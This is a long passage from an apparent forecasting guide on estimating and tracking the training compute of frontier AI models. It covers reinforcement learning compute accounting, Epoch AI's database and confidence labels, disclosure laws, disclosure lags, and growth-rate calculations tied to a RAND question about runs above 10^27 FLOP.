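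Reinforcement learning complicates the operation count because the model generates much of its own training data. In pre-training, the developer knows how many tokens went in, and each takes six operations per active parameter. In reinforcement learning, the model first attempts each problem, which takes about two operations per active parameter for every token it generates. The developer then trains on some of the attempts and may discard the rest. If the model makes ten attempts of equal length at one problem and the developer trains on two, generating all ten takes 20 operations per active parameter for each token of an attempt's length. Training on the two takes another 12, for a total of 32. An analyst who applied the usual formula to only those two attempts would count 12 and miss more than half of the compute.

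A better estimate would require knowing how many attempts the model made and how long they were, which developers rarely publish. Analysts can also reasonably disagree about whether generating the discarded attempts counts as training. It uses the same kind of computation as answering customers, but the developer could not have trained the model without it.

The hardware method avoids this dispute, because the chips are running either way, but its assumption about utilisation is less reliable for reinforcement learning. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, which usually keeps chips less busy than pre-training does. Chips may also wait while other machines run the model's programs and check the results. If Astra's run lasted 120 days, for example, and OpenAI spent the last 40 on reinforcement learning at 15 per cent utilisation, the average over the run would fall from 40 to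 about 32 per cent, and the estimated total from 1.04 × 10^27 to 8.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That difference is enough to change the answer to RAND's question, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the reinforcement learning took.

Brockman's remark that "so much of [Astra's] compute goes into safety and alignment", quoted by PC Gamer, makes the training total harder to estimate. Some of that compute is surely used for training and belongs in the total, but compute used to test finished versions or monitor customers' use does not. A count based on Astra's chips and days could also be too low, because it would miss any base model that OpenAI had trained earlier on other hardware.

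### Confidence labels and changes to estimates

Epoch AI's labels for these uncertainties ("confident", "likely" and "speculative") depend on how much its analysts had to assume. A record is "confident" if the developer reports the compute directly or gives enough detail to calculate it. It can also be "confident" when only utilisation is missing, since the range of 30 to 50 per cent is well within a factor of 3. MedBERT's record is "likely" because its precision was unknown. An estimate is "speculative" when the analysts have to supply a range for a basic input such as the hardware or the training time. Epoch AI says it also uses this label when a developer has said only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points.

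By these rules, Astra should be rated "likely" or "speculative", because the length and numerical format of its training run are unknown. A "confident" rating would be justified only if Epoch AI had information that OpenAI has not made public.

Each label describes the least certain of up to three figures in a record: compute, parameters and training data size. A model with a well-documented compute total but a guessed parameter count can be labelled "speculative", so filtering out speculative records will discard some good compute figures. The factors give 90 per cent intervals, so about one true value in ten will fall outside them even if Epoch AI judges its own uncertainty perfectly.

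Many estimates also depend on other estimates. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude Opus 4 by reasoning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used around 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Sonnet 4 might be a larger version of it, and that Opus 4 was larger still. This gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI recorded 1.5 × 10^26. If Anthropic published the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI might have to change all three estimates.

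Epoch AI used the reported compute of an earlier model to revise its estimate for Inflection-2.5, a chatbot model from the American company Inflection. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Taking GPT-4's compute as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI calculated 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the previous model, Inflection-2, which did worse on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI assumed that the better model had used at least as much and recorded 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead. This raised the estimate by only 19 per cent, far less than the uncertainty in the GPT-4 figure, but it put Inflection-2.5 on Epoch AI's list of models that had reached 10^25 FLOP.

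Epoch AI marks some other estimates as preliminary, such as the 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP it gave Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training the model. It records how it made each estimate and lets anyone download the whole database, so a forecaster can save a copy on the day a question opens and compare it with later versions. For Astra, a forecaster would want to watch the training time, because a longer run could put the estimate over RAND's threshold. If OpenAI disclosed a run of 130 days and Epoch AI had assumed 109, the same chips at the same utilisation would give 1.12 × 10^27 FLOP.

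## Tracking which large training runs have been made public

Forecasters can estimate the size of a training run only if they know it took place. Developers announce almost every model they want to sell, but they now reveal little about how they trained it, and neither the European Union nor the United States requires them to publish how much compute they used. Forecasters therefore rely on databases that outsiders compile from partial evidence, and a large run may not appear in one until months after it ends.

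### What developers publish

Developers are much more open about test scores than about training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about the leading model each offered in May 2025. Twelve had published the results of capability tests, but only five had published the size of their training data. Six, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, did not properly report basic facts such as the model's size and architecture.

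Nine of the questions concern compute. They cover the compute used for the final run, the total including experiments, the length of the run, the number and type of chips, who owns the computers, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides its compute among its teams. The table shows the percentage scores for these questions converted into points.

| Company | Model | Compute points (out of 9) |
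|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 1 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0 |

The average is 26 per cent, but IBM and Writer earned 18 of the 30 points. The other 11 companies earned 12 of a possible 99 points, and seven of the 12 were for naming the owner of the computers, which was usually the company itself. IBM and Writer were also the only companies to state the compute of the final run, and neither trains models with close to the record amount of compute. IBM said the final pre-training run of its Granite 3 8B model cost $2 million, less than 0.5 per cent of Infobae's estimate for Astra.

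The index probably understates what a determined outsider can learn. xAI did not submit a report, so the researchers looked for its disclosures in sources such as company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. Grok 3 scored one point out of nine, but xAI's public statements helped Epoch AI make a high-precision estimate, and executives' remarks revealed Astra's hardware. Tracking large runs therefore requires following interviews and social media as well as technical reports.

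### How disclosure has changed

The average score on the index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The score fell partly because the researchers made the test harder, keeping only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and making several others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the centre that runs the project. This matters for tracking compute because several developers first disclosed their FLOP totals in their 2024 reports.

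AI21 Labs is a clearer case of growing secrecy. In 2024 it said that its leading model had taken 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but in 2025 it gave no figure. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late.

Secrecy can also make a trend look flat. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped reporting parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models during this period, so the plateau may exist only because the companies with the largest models left the sample. Estimated training compute kept rising over the same years.

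Developers have published compute figures for very few of the largest models. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of runs above 10^25 FLOP, only Inflection-2 has a figure marked as directly reported. The true count is at least two (6 per cent), because Meta's paper on Llama 3.1-405B also states a total, although Epoch AI lists that model's figure as an estimate from parameters and data. Eight of the 33, four from OpenAI and four from Google, have no figure, only a judgement that they passed 10^25 FLOP.

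According to Epoch AI's *Records*, 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the whole database, or 38 per cent, had a training compute figure in November 2026. These figures include analysts' estimates as well as developers' own disclosures, so the share disclosed by developers is lower. The inputs to those estimates are often missing too. Only 23 per cent of the records give the number of chips, 15 per cent the training time and 2 per cent the utilisation. The database lists the method behind each compute figure, so anyone who downloads the data can calculate the developer-stated share for a given size or year.

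### How Epoch AI finds large models

Epoch AI adds a model to its database if reliable documents show that it exists, if it learns from data, and if someone has trained it. The model need not be for sale. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* classes a model as "notable" if, for example, it had the best results on a recognised test, has more than a million monthly users or was expensive to train. The cost threshold is $1 million or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If Astra cost $500 million, the threshold is now $5 million, and some models that would have qualified on cost a few years ago no longer do.

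Notable models are a poor sample of models trained with far less compute than the record. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The sample misses far fewer models near the record, where RAND's question will resolve, because very expensive models qualify as notable on cost alone.

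Epoch AI's pages also define some terms differently. One page requires more than 5,000 citations for a model to count as highly cited, while *AI Models* requires more than 1,000. The overview page defines "frontier" models as the top ten by training compute at release, but the list of database fields defines them as the top five. An analyst who quotes a growth rate for frontier models should say which definition the rate is based on.

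Epoch AI's staff find new models by following the news and the leading companies' releases, and through a weekly automated web search. They aim to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. For its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI did a more thorough search. Its analysts reviewed all recent releases by seven companies with enough hardware to train one: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. They looked more briefly at other developers and checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

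They also searched public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or users' votes, for models they had missed. Any model that did at least as well as the weakest of the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra became a candidate. For Chinese models, they used two China-focused leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena, and examined every model that scored above those known to fall just short of 10^25 FLOP. Video models have no standard tests, so the analysts looked for ones that users preferred to Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

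The leaderboard search is good at finding large models that score high. It would miss a large model with disappointing scores, or one that nobody had tested. It also produces more false leads every year, because developers can now match the original GPT-4's performance with far less compute.

Four of the 33 models are Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Zhipu's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. Epoch AI could estimate the training compute of three of them from parameters and data. A Chinese developer that kept a large model off the leaderboards could still escape notice, which is one reason to be less sure about the non-US half of RAND's question.

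The figure of 33 is also old, dating from mid-2025, although Epoch AI's page still showed it in November 2026. According to Epoch AI, developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024. If that rate merely held steady, about 34 more came out between June 2025 and November 2026, which would roughly double the total.

Even for mid-2025, the count was uncertain. Epoch AI listed another 22 models that it thought were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, though it could not rule out that they used more. It says it doesn't count different versions of the same base model separately, yet OpenAI's o1 and o3 have separate entries, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built both on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If they share a base model with each other or with GPT-4o, applying that rule strictly would lower the count.

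### What the law makes public

Several laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but they send most of the information to officials.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What officials receive | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice within two weeks; compute and training time on request | A list of models with systemic risk and a summary of each model's training data |
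| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Basic facts about each new frontier model; large developers' safety frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Incident reports | Large developers' safety frameworks |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 | Training plans, safety test results and large computing clusters | Nothing directly |

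Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines count compute used to generate synthetic training data, so the official total for a model can be higher than an outside estimate. Developers must also document their compute and training time, but they only have to give this information to regulators who ask for it.

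The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. A forecaster should check whether the list is out, because it could reveal models that Epoch AI has missed. However, the list would provide little information about the size of training runs, because the Act does not require it to include compute totals and the Commission can add models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold if it considers them capable enough. Even confirmation that a model had passed that threshold would be of little use for a question about one 100 times higher.

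The public summary of training data gives the amount of data only in broad ranges, so nobody can use it to work out the compute. Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires little public disclosure from developers, and that its code of practice only encourages them to consider publishing more. The duties took effect in August 2025 and penalties a year later, so the 2025 index came too early to show their effect.

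California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer releasing a new model above this threshold must publish a report with the release date, intended uses and other basic facts, but does not have to disclose the training compute. If the developer says it is publishing the report because SB 53 applies to the model, it effectively confirms that training exceeded 10^26 operations. The public learns less about training compute from the other rules. A report without that statement is weaker evidence, since a cautious company might publish one for a smaller model.

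Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send California's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries may cover models that customers never see, but they are exempt from public records requests. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but does not require them to publish compute either.

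The US government would have learned much more under Executive Order 14110, on which the annulled Metaculus question relied. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It required companies to report models above 10^26 operations while they were still planning or training them. Companies also had to report the location and total capacity of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. Astra's chips had a peak of 2.5 × 10^20 on the assumptions in the previous section, so officials would have known about the cluster and the run before Astra's release if the order had still been in force.

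### How long runs stay hidden

The disclosure lag is the time between the end of a training run and when the public can identify it and estimate its size. The release date is usually known, but developers seldom say when training ended. Three older models give a rough idea of the wait before release.

| Model | End of training | Release | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 6.5 to 7.5 months |
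| Llama 3.1-405B | After 18 April 2024 | 23 July 2024 | Less than 96 days |
| Grok 3 | Pre-training over by 3 January 2025 | 17 February 2025 | About 45 days from the end of pre-training |

OpenAI gave the date GPT-4 finished training in its technical report. Meta said on 18 April 2024 that its largest Llama 3 model was still in training, so the public knew about it before the run ended. Musk announced the end of Grok 3's pre-training on 3 January 2025, but post-training probably continued after that, so the time from the end of training to release was probably less than 45 days.

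The time between the end of Astra's training and its release is harder to determine. If Astra was the model that Sam Altman described as in training on 12 March 2026, and the run lasted 109 days, training ended by 29 June, at least 66 days before release. If the run lasted 150 days, the minimum is 25 days. Epoch AI had a public estimate of Astra's size by 22 October, at most 49 days after release.

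The lag matters for RAND's question because its deadline of 31 May 2027 applies to publication. If the developer moves as fast as xAI did with Grok 3, it has to finish pre-training by about mid-April. At GPT-4's pace, it would have had to finish training by October 2026. A forecaster who counts every chip that will be working in May will therefore overestimate the chance of a "yes".

The lag also means that the largest run in existence is probably larger than the largest one made public. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest finished run would be about 1.5 times as large as the largest public one with a three-month lag, and about 2.6 times as large with a seven-month lag. A constant lag does not affect the measured growth rate, because it delays every point equally, but a lengthening lag lowers it. If the lag rose from two months to seven over two years, 24 months of disclosures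 would cover only 19 months of growth, and fivefold annual growth would look like 3.6-fold.

### Missing models and the newest months

Some training runs never become public, and Epoch AI points out that its data cannot include a model that no one outside the company has heard of. It argues that the largest models at any time are probably known, since mostly smaller ones go unreported. This is plausible for developers who need customers to pay for expensive training runs. But a large, capable model can also stay inside the company, as in 2026, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in tests. That model became known anyway, though outsiders might not have noticed it if OpenAI had said nothing.

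Developers may withhold a large model because it performs too poorly to sell or because it is too dangerous to release. Both omissions make the public record understate training compute, but they have opposite effects on the apparent link between compute and capability. Leaving out failures makes large runs look more reliable than they are, while leaving out dangerous models hides some of the strongest results.

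Nobody knows how much compute goes into hidden runs. Denain and Wu found that final runs take only a minority of research and development compute spending. Much of the rest could have gone into hidden runs, but most of it may have gone into many small experiments, so the finding is not evidence that a hidden run broke the record.

The database can include models that developers have announced but not released, but their records may go out of date. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, and Epoch AI's list still showed it as in training in November 2026. An analyst who relied on that entry would assume that Meta had been training the model for more than a year and a half.

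Any such dataset also undercounts the most recent months, because analysts are still finding models and estimating their compute. Stanford HAI's report used a copy of Epoch AI's data from 12 February 2026 and counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025. The web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI found more 2025 models after February. The report counted 95 notable models worldwide in 2025, down from 98 in 2024. Adding the 14 extra American and Chinese models would turn that fall into a rise, unless the 2024 count also grew.

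When tracking the largest known training run, lacking a compute estimate for a model is a bigger problem than not knowing the model exists. Astra was widely known on the day of its release, but it could not replace Grok 4 in a chart of training compute until someone had estimated its total. A forecaster can measure this delay by recording when each large model is released and when it first gets a compute estimate. Until the delay has been measured, the last three months of data are best treated as incomplete, and perhaps the last six for less prominent developers.

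### Keeping a log

A log lets a forecaster see what the public knew on a given date, which the current version of a database can't show. It should have one row for each claim, because there can be several conflicting claims about a single model. The table shows how the first rows for Astra might look.

| Date | Claim | Source | Estimate (FLOP) | Confidence | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2026 | OpenAI is training a new leading model in Abilene | Sam Altman, quoted by *GPT 6* | None | None | December: probably Astra, not confirmed |
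| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra | OpenAI | None | None | None |
| 22 October 2026 | Astra is the largest entry in Epoch AI's database | Heffernan | 9.4 × 10^26 | Likely | None |
| October 2026 | Astra used just under 10^27 FLOP | Internazionale | Just under 10^27 | Likely | December: probably the same estimate as Heffernan's |
| December 2026 | About 100,000 GB200 chips, run length unknown | Forecaster's calculation from executives' remarks | 5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 | Likely | None |

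The forecaster can fill it in as follows:

1. **Date.** Enter the day on which the claim became public. If the claim is about an earlier event, such as the end of training, put that date in the claim itself so that the lag can be calculated later.
2. **Claim.** Write down what the source actually said, and whether it concerns the model's existence, its compute or its hardware. "More than 100,000 GPUs" should not become "100,000 GPUs".
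3. **Source.** Trace the claim to the person or organisation that first made it. Two newspapers that repeat one estimate count as one piece of evidence.
4. **Estimate.** Keep the calculation with the result. Epoch AI's note on Llama 2-70B, a Meta model, is a good example. It multiplies chip-hours by speed and utilisation to get 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, then checks this against parameters and data, which give 8.4 × 10^23.
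5. **Confidence.** Use Epoch AI's labels, but apply them to compute alone.
6. **Revision.** Never overwrite an old estimate. Add a new row with the date and the reason for the change, and refer to it in the old one.

Epoch AI updates its database daily, and the forecaster should download it once a week and compare it with the previous copy. Model names are unique in the database, so a simple script can list new models and changed compute figures. The forecaster should separately check leaderboards, company announcements and executives' interviews, where a claim may appear before it reaches the database. Recording searches that find nothing is also useful. If a developer has had a very large cluster running for six months without releasing a new model, a dated note recording this may be the first sign of a hidden run.

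## Measuring past growth and the growth a jump would require

A forecaster with a list of models' release dates and compute estimates can calculate how fast training compute has grown and how fast it would have to grow to reach a threshold by a deadline. Comparing the two rates is a good first test of a forecast. But the past rate depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes, and the record for training compute rises in jumps.

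### Fitting a growth factor

The growth factor is the multiple by which training compute rises in a year. To estimate it, an analyst plots the base-10 logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fits the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, and raising 10 to the power of the slope gives the growth factor.

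Three record runs illustrate the method. GPT-3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 used 3.1 × 10^23, 2.1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with base-10 logarithms of 23.49, 25.32 and 26.70. GPT-4 and Grok 4 came out 2.8 and 5.1 years after GPT-3. The best-fit line through the three points has a slope of 0.63, which means compute grew 4.2x a year. Adding Astra, at 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, lowers the slope to 0.57 and the growth to 3.7x a year.

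A single model has much less influence on the estimate in a large sample. Epoch AI's May 2024 study had compute estimates for 333 notable models published since 2010, up from 98 in its 2022 study. The analysts used the bootstrap to measure how much the result depended on which models were in the sample. They drew a new sample at random from the original, so that some models appeared several times and others not at all, and fitted the line again. They repeated this many times, and the middle 90 per cent of the resulting growth factors gave the 90 per cent interval.

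| Models | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Running top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Running top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | About 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Running top ten, with them | About 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
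| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Running top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

The "running top ten" consists of models that were among the ten largest at release. Epoch AI summarized these results as growth of 4x to 5x a year.

### What moves the result

The choice of models can matter more than the intervals suggest. In 2022, Epoch AI defined frontier models differently, as those well above the average compute of their time. Applied to the 2024 data, that definition gives growth of 3.7x a year, with an interval of 3.4x to 4.0x. The running top ten gives 5.3x, with a lower bound of 4.9x. The intervals don't overlap because the bootstrap measures only sampling variation, not the effect of the definition. The size of the top group hardly matters, since every size from five to 20 models gives between 5.15x and 5.44x.

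Training compute for language models grew by 9.5x a year because they started small and caught up with the largest systems of other kinds around 2020. After that, growth for the largest language models fell to about 5x a year. Projecting the 9.5x rate forward would assume that language models are still catching up. Projecting from a narrow selection of models is just as risky. OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone give a rate of 10.9x a year, but that estimate is based on only five models, and its interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x.

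The measured growth rate also depends on the start date. The compute of the top ten models grew 6.9x a year between 2010 and June 2020, but 4.2x a year after 2018. Epoch AI compared a straight line with a bent one, penalizing the bent line for its extra flexibility, and the bent line scored better in every resample. However, the bend could fall anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019, and the analysts were not confident about its cause. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute of the leading models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about 11.5x a year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative cites this estimate in the background to its question.

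The two AlphaGo systems in the table are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in October 2017. They used most of their training compute to generate training data by simulating games. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred estimate because they were unlike most modern machine learning and far larger than other models of their time. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, so the rate after 2018 drops from 4.2x to 3.3x. They make almost no difference to the rate over the whole period since 2010.

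The case for leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero is weaker today, because developers of frontier language models also use a lot of compute to generate training data through reinforcement learning. But the two models are no longer outliers in Epoch AI's later data. A table ending in September 2025 puts AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20, which makes them only the tenth- and fifth-largest models in the table when they came out. A year before AlphaGo Zero, Google's translation system GNMT had used ten times as much compute. Estimated growth rates can therefore change years later when analysts revise old compute estimates.

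Epoch AI fitted a new line to the 428 notable models in the later data and found that training compute grew 4.7x a year, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, although the text above the table still gives 4.4x. Release date explains only 60 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so the growth factor is a poor guide to the training compute of any one model. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came out within a month of Grok 4 but used about a nine-hundredth of the compute.

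The latest estimate is that training compute for language models in the running top five has grown 5x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives an interval of 4x to 6x. Epoch AI's update of 5 November 2026 puts the total rise since 2020 at about 10,000x. At 5x a year, growth from January 2020 would reach that total after 5.7 years, in September 2025. The fit may therefore not include Astra, though 10,000 is a round number and the exact starting point is unclear.

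None of these intervals allows for errors that many estimates share. Such an error changes the slope of the line if it grows over time, whereas a constant error only moves the whole line up or down. For example, if developers became more secretive over five years, and analysts went from estimating the largest models' training compute correctly to underestimating it by a factor of two, true growth of 5x a year would be measured as about 4.4x.

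### The growth a threshold requires

The required growth is the yearly growth factor that would take the record from its present level to the threshold by the deadline:

g = (threshold / record)^(1 / years)

A threefold rise in six months, for example, requires 3^(1/0.5), or 9x a year. The table gives the required growth for other cases.

| Rise in the record | In 6 months | In 12 months | In 18 months | In 24 months |
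|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4x a year | 2x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 3x | 9x a year | 3x | 2.1x | 1.7x |
| 5x | 25x a year | 5x | 2.9x | 2.2x |
| 10x | 100x a year | 10x | 4.6x | 3.2x |

A tenfold rise in 18 months equals growth of about 4.6x per year, slightly below the trend of 5x per year, while the same rise in six months equals 100x per year, or 20 times the trend's growth factor. Errors in the estimate of the current record also matter more over shorter periods. If the true record is 1.5 times the estimate, the calculated annual growth factor is 1.5 times too high for a 12-month period and 2.25 times too high for a six-month period.

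The formula also gives the time that a rise takes, which is the logarithm of the multiple divided by the logarithm of the growth factor.

| Growth a year | Time for 2x | Time for 3x | Time for 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 5 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| 4x | 6 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 3x | 8 months | 12 months | 25 months |
| 2x | 12 months | 19 months | 40 months |

The RAND question opened 1.7 years before its publication deadline. The US half required a doubling of Grok 4's compute in that time, which takes growth of 1.5x a year. That is far below every growth rate in Epoch AI's 2024 study, so a forecaster who considered only this comparison would have put the chance of a "yes" very high.

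The other half of the question was much harder. The largest non-US model in Epoch AI's table is GLM-4-Plus, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^27 FLOP from there required a 28-fold rise, or 7x a year from when the question opened. But GLM-4-Plus was already a year old by then. Measured from its release in August 2024, the required growth was only 3.3x a year, which looks quite achievable.

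Which of the two rates is right depends on whether developers were training larger models that year that were not yet public. If they were, 3.3x would be the fairer figure, but the table contains no evidence of this. The largest non-US model after GLM-4-Plus was ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, used only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The non-US record had stalled, so 7x was the better guide. On this evidence, the crowd's 55 per cent for a non-US developer in December 2025 looks too high.

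By 1 December 2026, Astra had reduced the required growth on the US side to 1.13x a year, which is too small to mean much given the error in the estimate for Astra. On the non-US side, the required growth depends on the current record, which the forecaster has to look up first. It would be about 800x a year if the record were still GLM-4-Plus, and 100x a year even if the record were 10^26 FLOP.

### How often the record has jumped

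The formula assumes smooth growth, but the record stays flat until someone releases a larger model. The table lists each new record since GPT-3, using Epoch AI's figures up to Grok 4 and Heffernan's figure for Astra.

| Record run | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous record | Months since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | | |
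| Jurassic-1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| FLAN 137B (Google) | September 2021 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.25 | 7.0 |
| Minerva (Google) | June 2022 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.08 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.05 | 7.8 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
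| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1.9 | 13.8 |

Only FLAN, GPT-4 and Grok 3 more than tripled the record, and together they account for about 70 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. No model has raised the record tenfold. The figure for Grok 3 is lower than the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list because Epoch AI has since revised it. With the old figure, the jump to Grok 3 would be 9.2-fold, and Grok 4 would raise the record only very slightly.

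The FLAN figure is doubtful because Google made FLAN by fine-tuning a version of its LaMDA model, and the same table lists LaMDA at only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Without FLAN, the record would have risen in smaller steps through Megatron-Turing NLG and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan before PaLM took it to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

A forecaster can calculate frequencies from the list by comparing the record on the first day of each month from January 2020 to December 2026 with the record six or twelve months later. The record at the start of 2020 was 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, set by AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II. The count assumes that no developer beat Astra's record before 1 December 2026. A model with training compute between that of Grok 4 and Astra would not change the count, because Astra used less than three times as much compute as Grok 4.

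| Length of window | Number of windows | Rise of at least 3x | Rise of at least 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 78 | 18 (23%) | 1 (1%) |
| Twelve months | 72 | 36 (50%) | 11 (15%) |

The record for training compute rises in jumps, so it at least tripled in almost a quarter of six-month windows. Smooth growth at 5x a year would raise it only 2.2x in each window. It is therefore a mistake to reject a threefold rise in six months because it requires growth of 9x a year. The jumps also make threefold rises over twelve months less common than the trend implies, since smooth growth would produce one in every twelve-month window.

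These percentages are less precise than they look because the windows overlap. All 18 six-month windows with a threefold rise come from three jumps, to FLAN, GPT-4 and Grok 3, each of which appears in six windows. The period contains only 13 separate half-years. If these are independent, three jumps in 13 half-years are compatible with a true frequency of between 7 and 49 per cent. Removing FLAN lowers the six-month count from 18 to 14 but leaves the twelve-month count at 36.

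The tenfold rises are even less certain. The only six-month window with such a rise, and seven of the 11 twelve-month windows, compare Gemini Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP with Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10^26, a rise of exactly tenfold. If Grok 4's estimate were 2 per cent lower, all eight would fall below tenfold, leaving no six-month windows and four twelve-month ones. The starting month matters as much. The record rose at least tenfold in two of the six years from 2020 to 2025 if each year begins on 1 January, but in no year if each begins on 1 July.

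### The slowdown since Grok 4

From Grok 4 to Astra, the record rose 1.9-fold in just under 14 months, or 1.7x a year. At 5x a year, it would have risen 6.4-fold, to 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP. At 4x a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is the top of the range consistent with the hardware evidence for Astra, so an error in Astra's estimate probably can't explain the whole shortfall. The apparent severity of the slowdown depends on where the measurement begins.

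| Starting point | Years to Astra | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.3 | 3.6x |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 3.0x |
| Gemini Ultra | 2.7 | 2.9x |
| Grok 3 | 1.5 | 1.9x |
| Grok 4 | 1.2 | 1.7x |

One explanation is that nothing has changed and the record is between jumps. The record has grown this slowly before. More than 14 months after GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo used only 1.2 times its compute, but within another eight months PaLM had reached eight times GPT-3's compute. After Gemini Ultra, no model set a new record for 14 months, and then Grok 3 raised it sevenfold.

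The computing capacity of the largest data centre has also grown, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. The largest site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, just before Grok 4's release, and the largest in November 2026 had five times as many. Developers could therefore have trained a much larger model than Astra by late 2026, although it might not have been ready for release.

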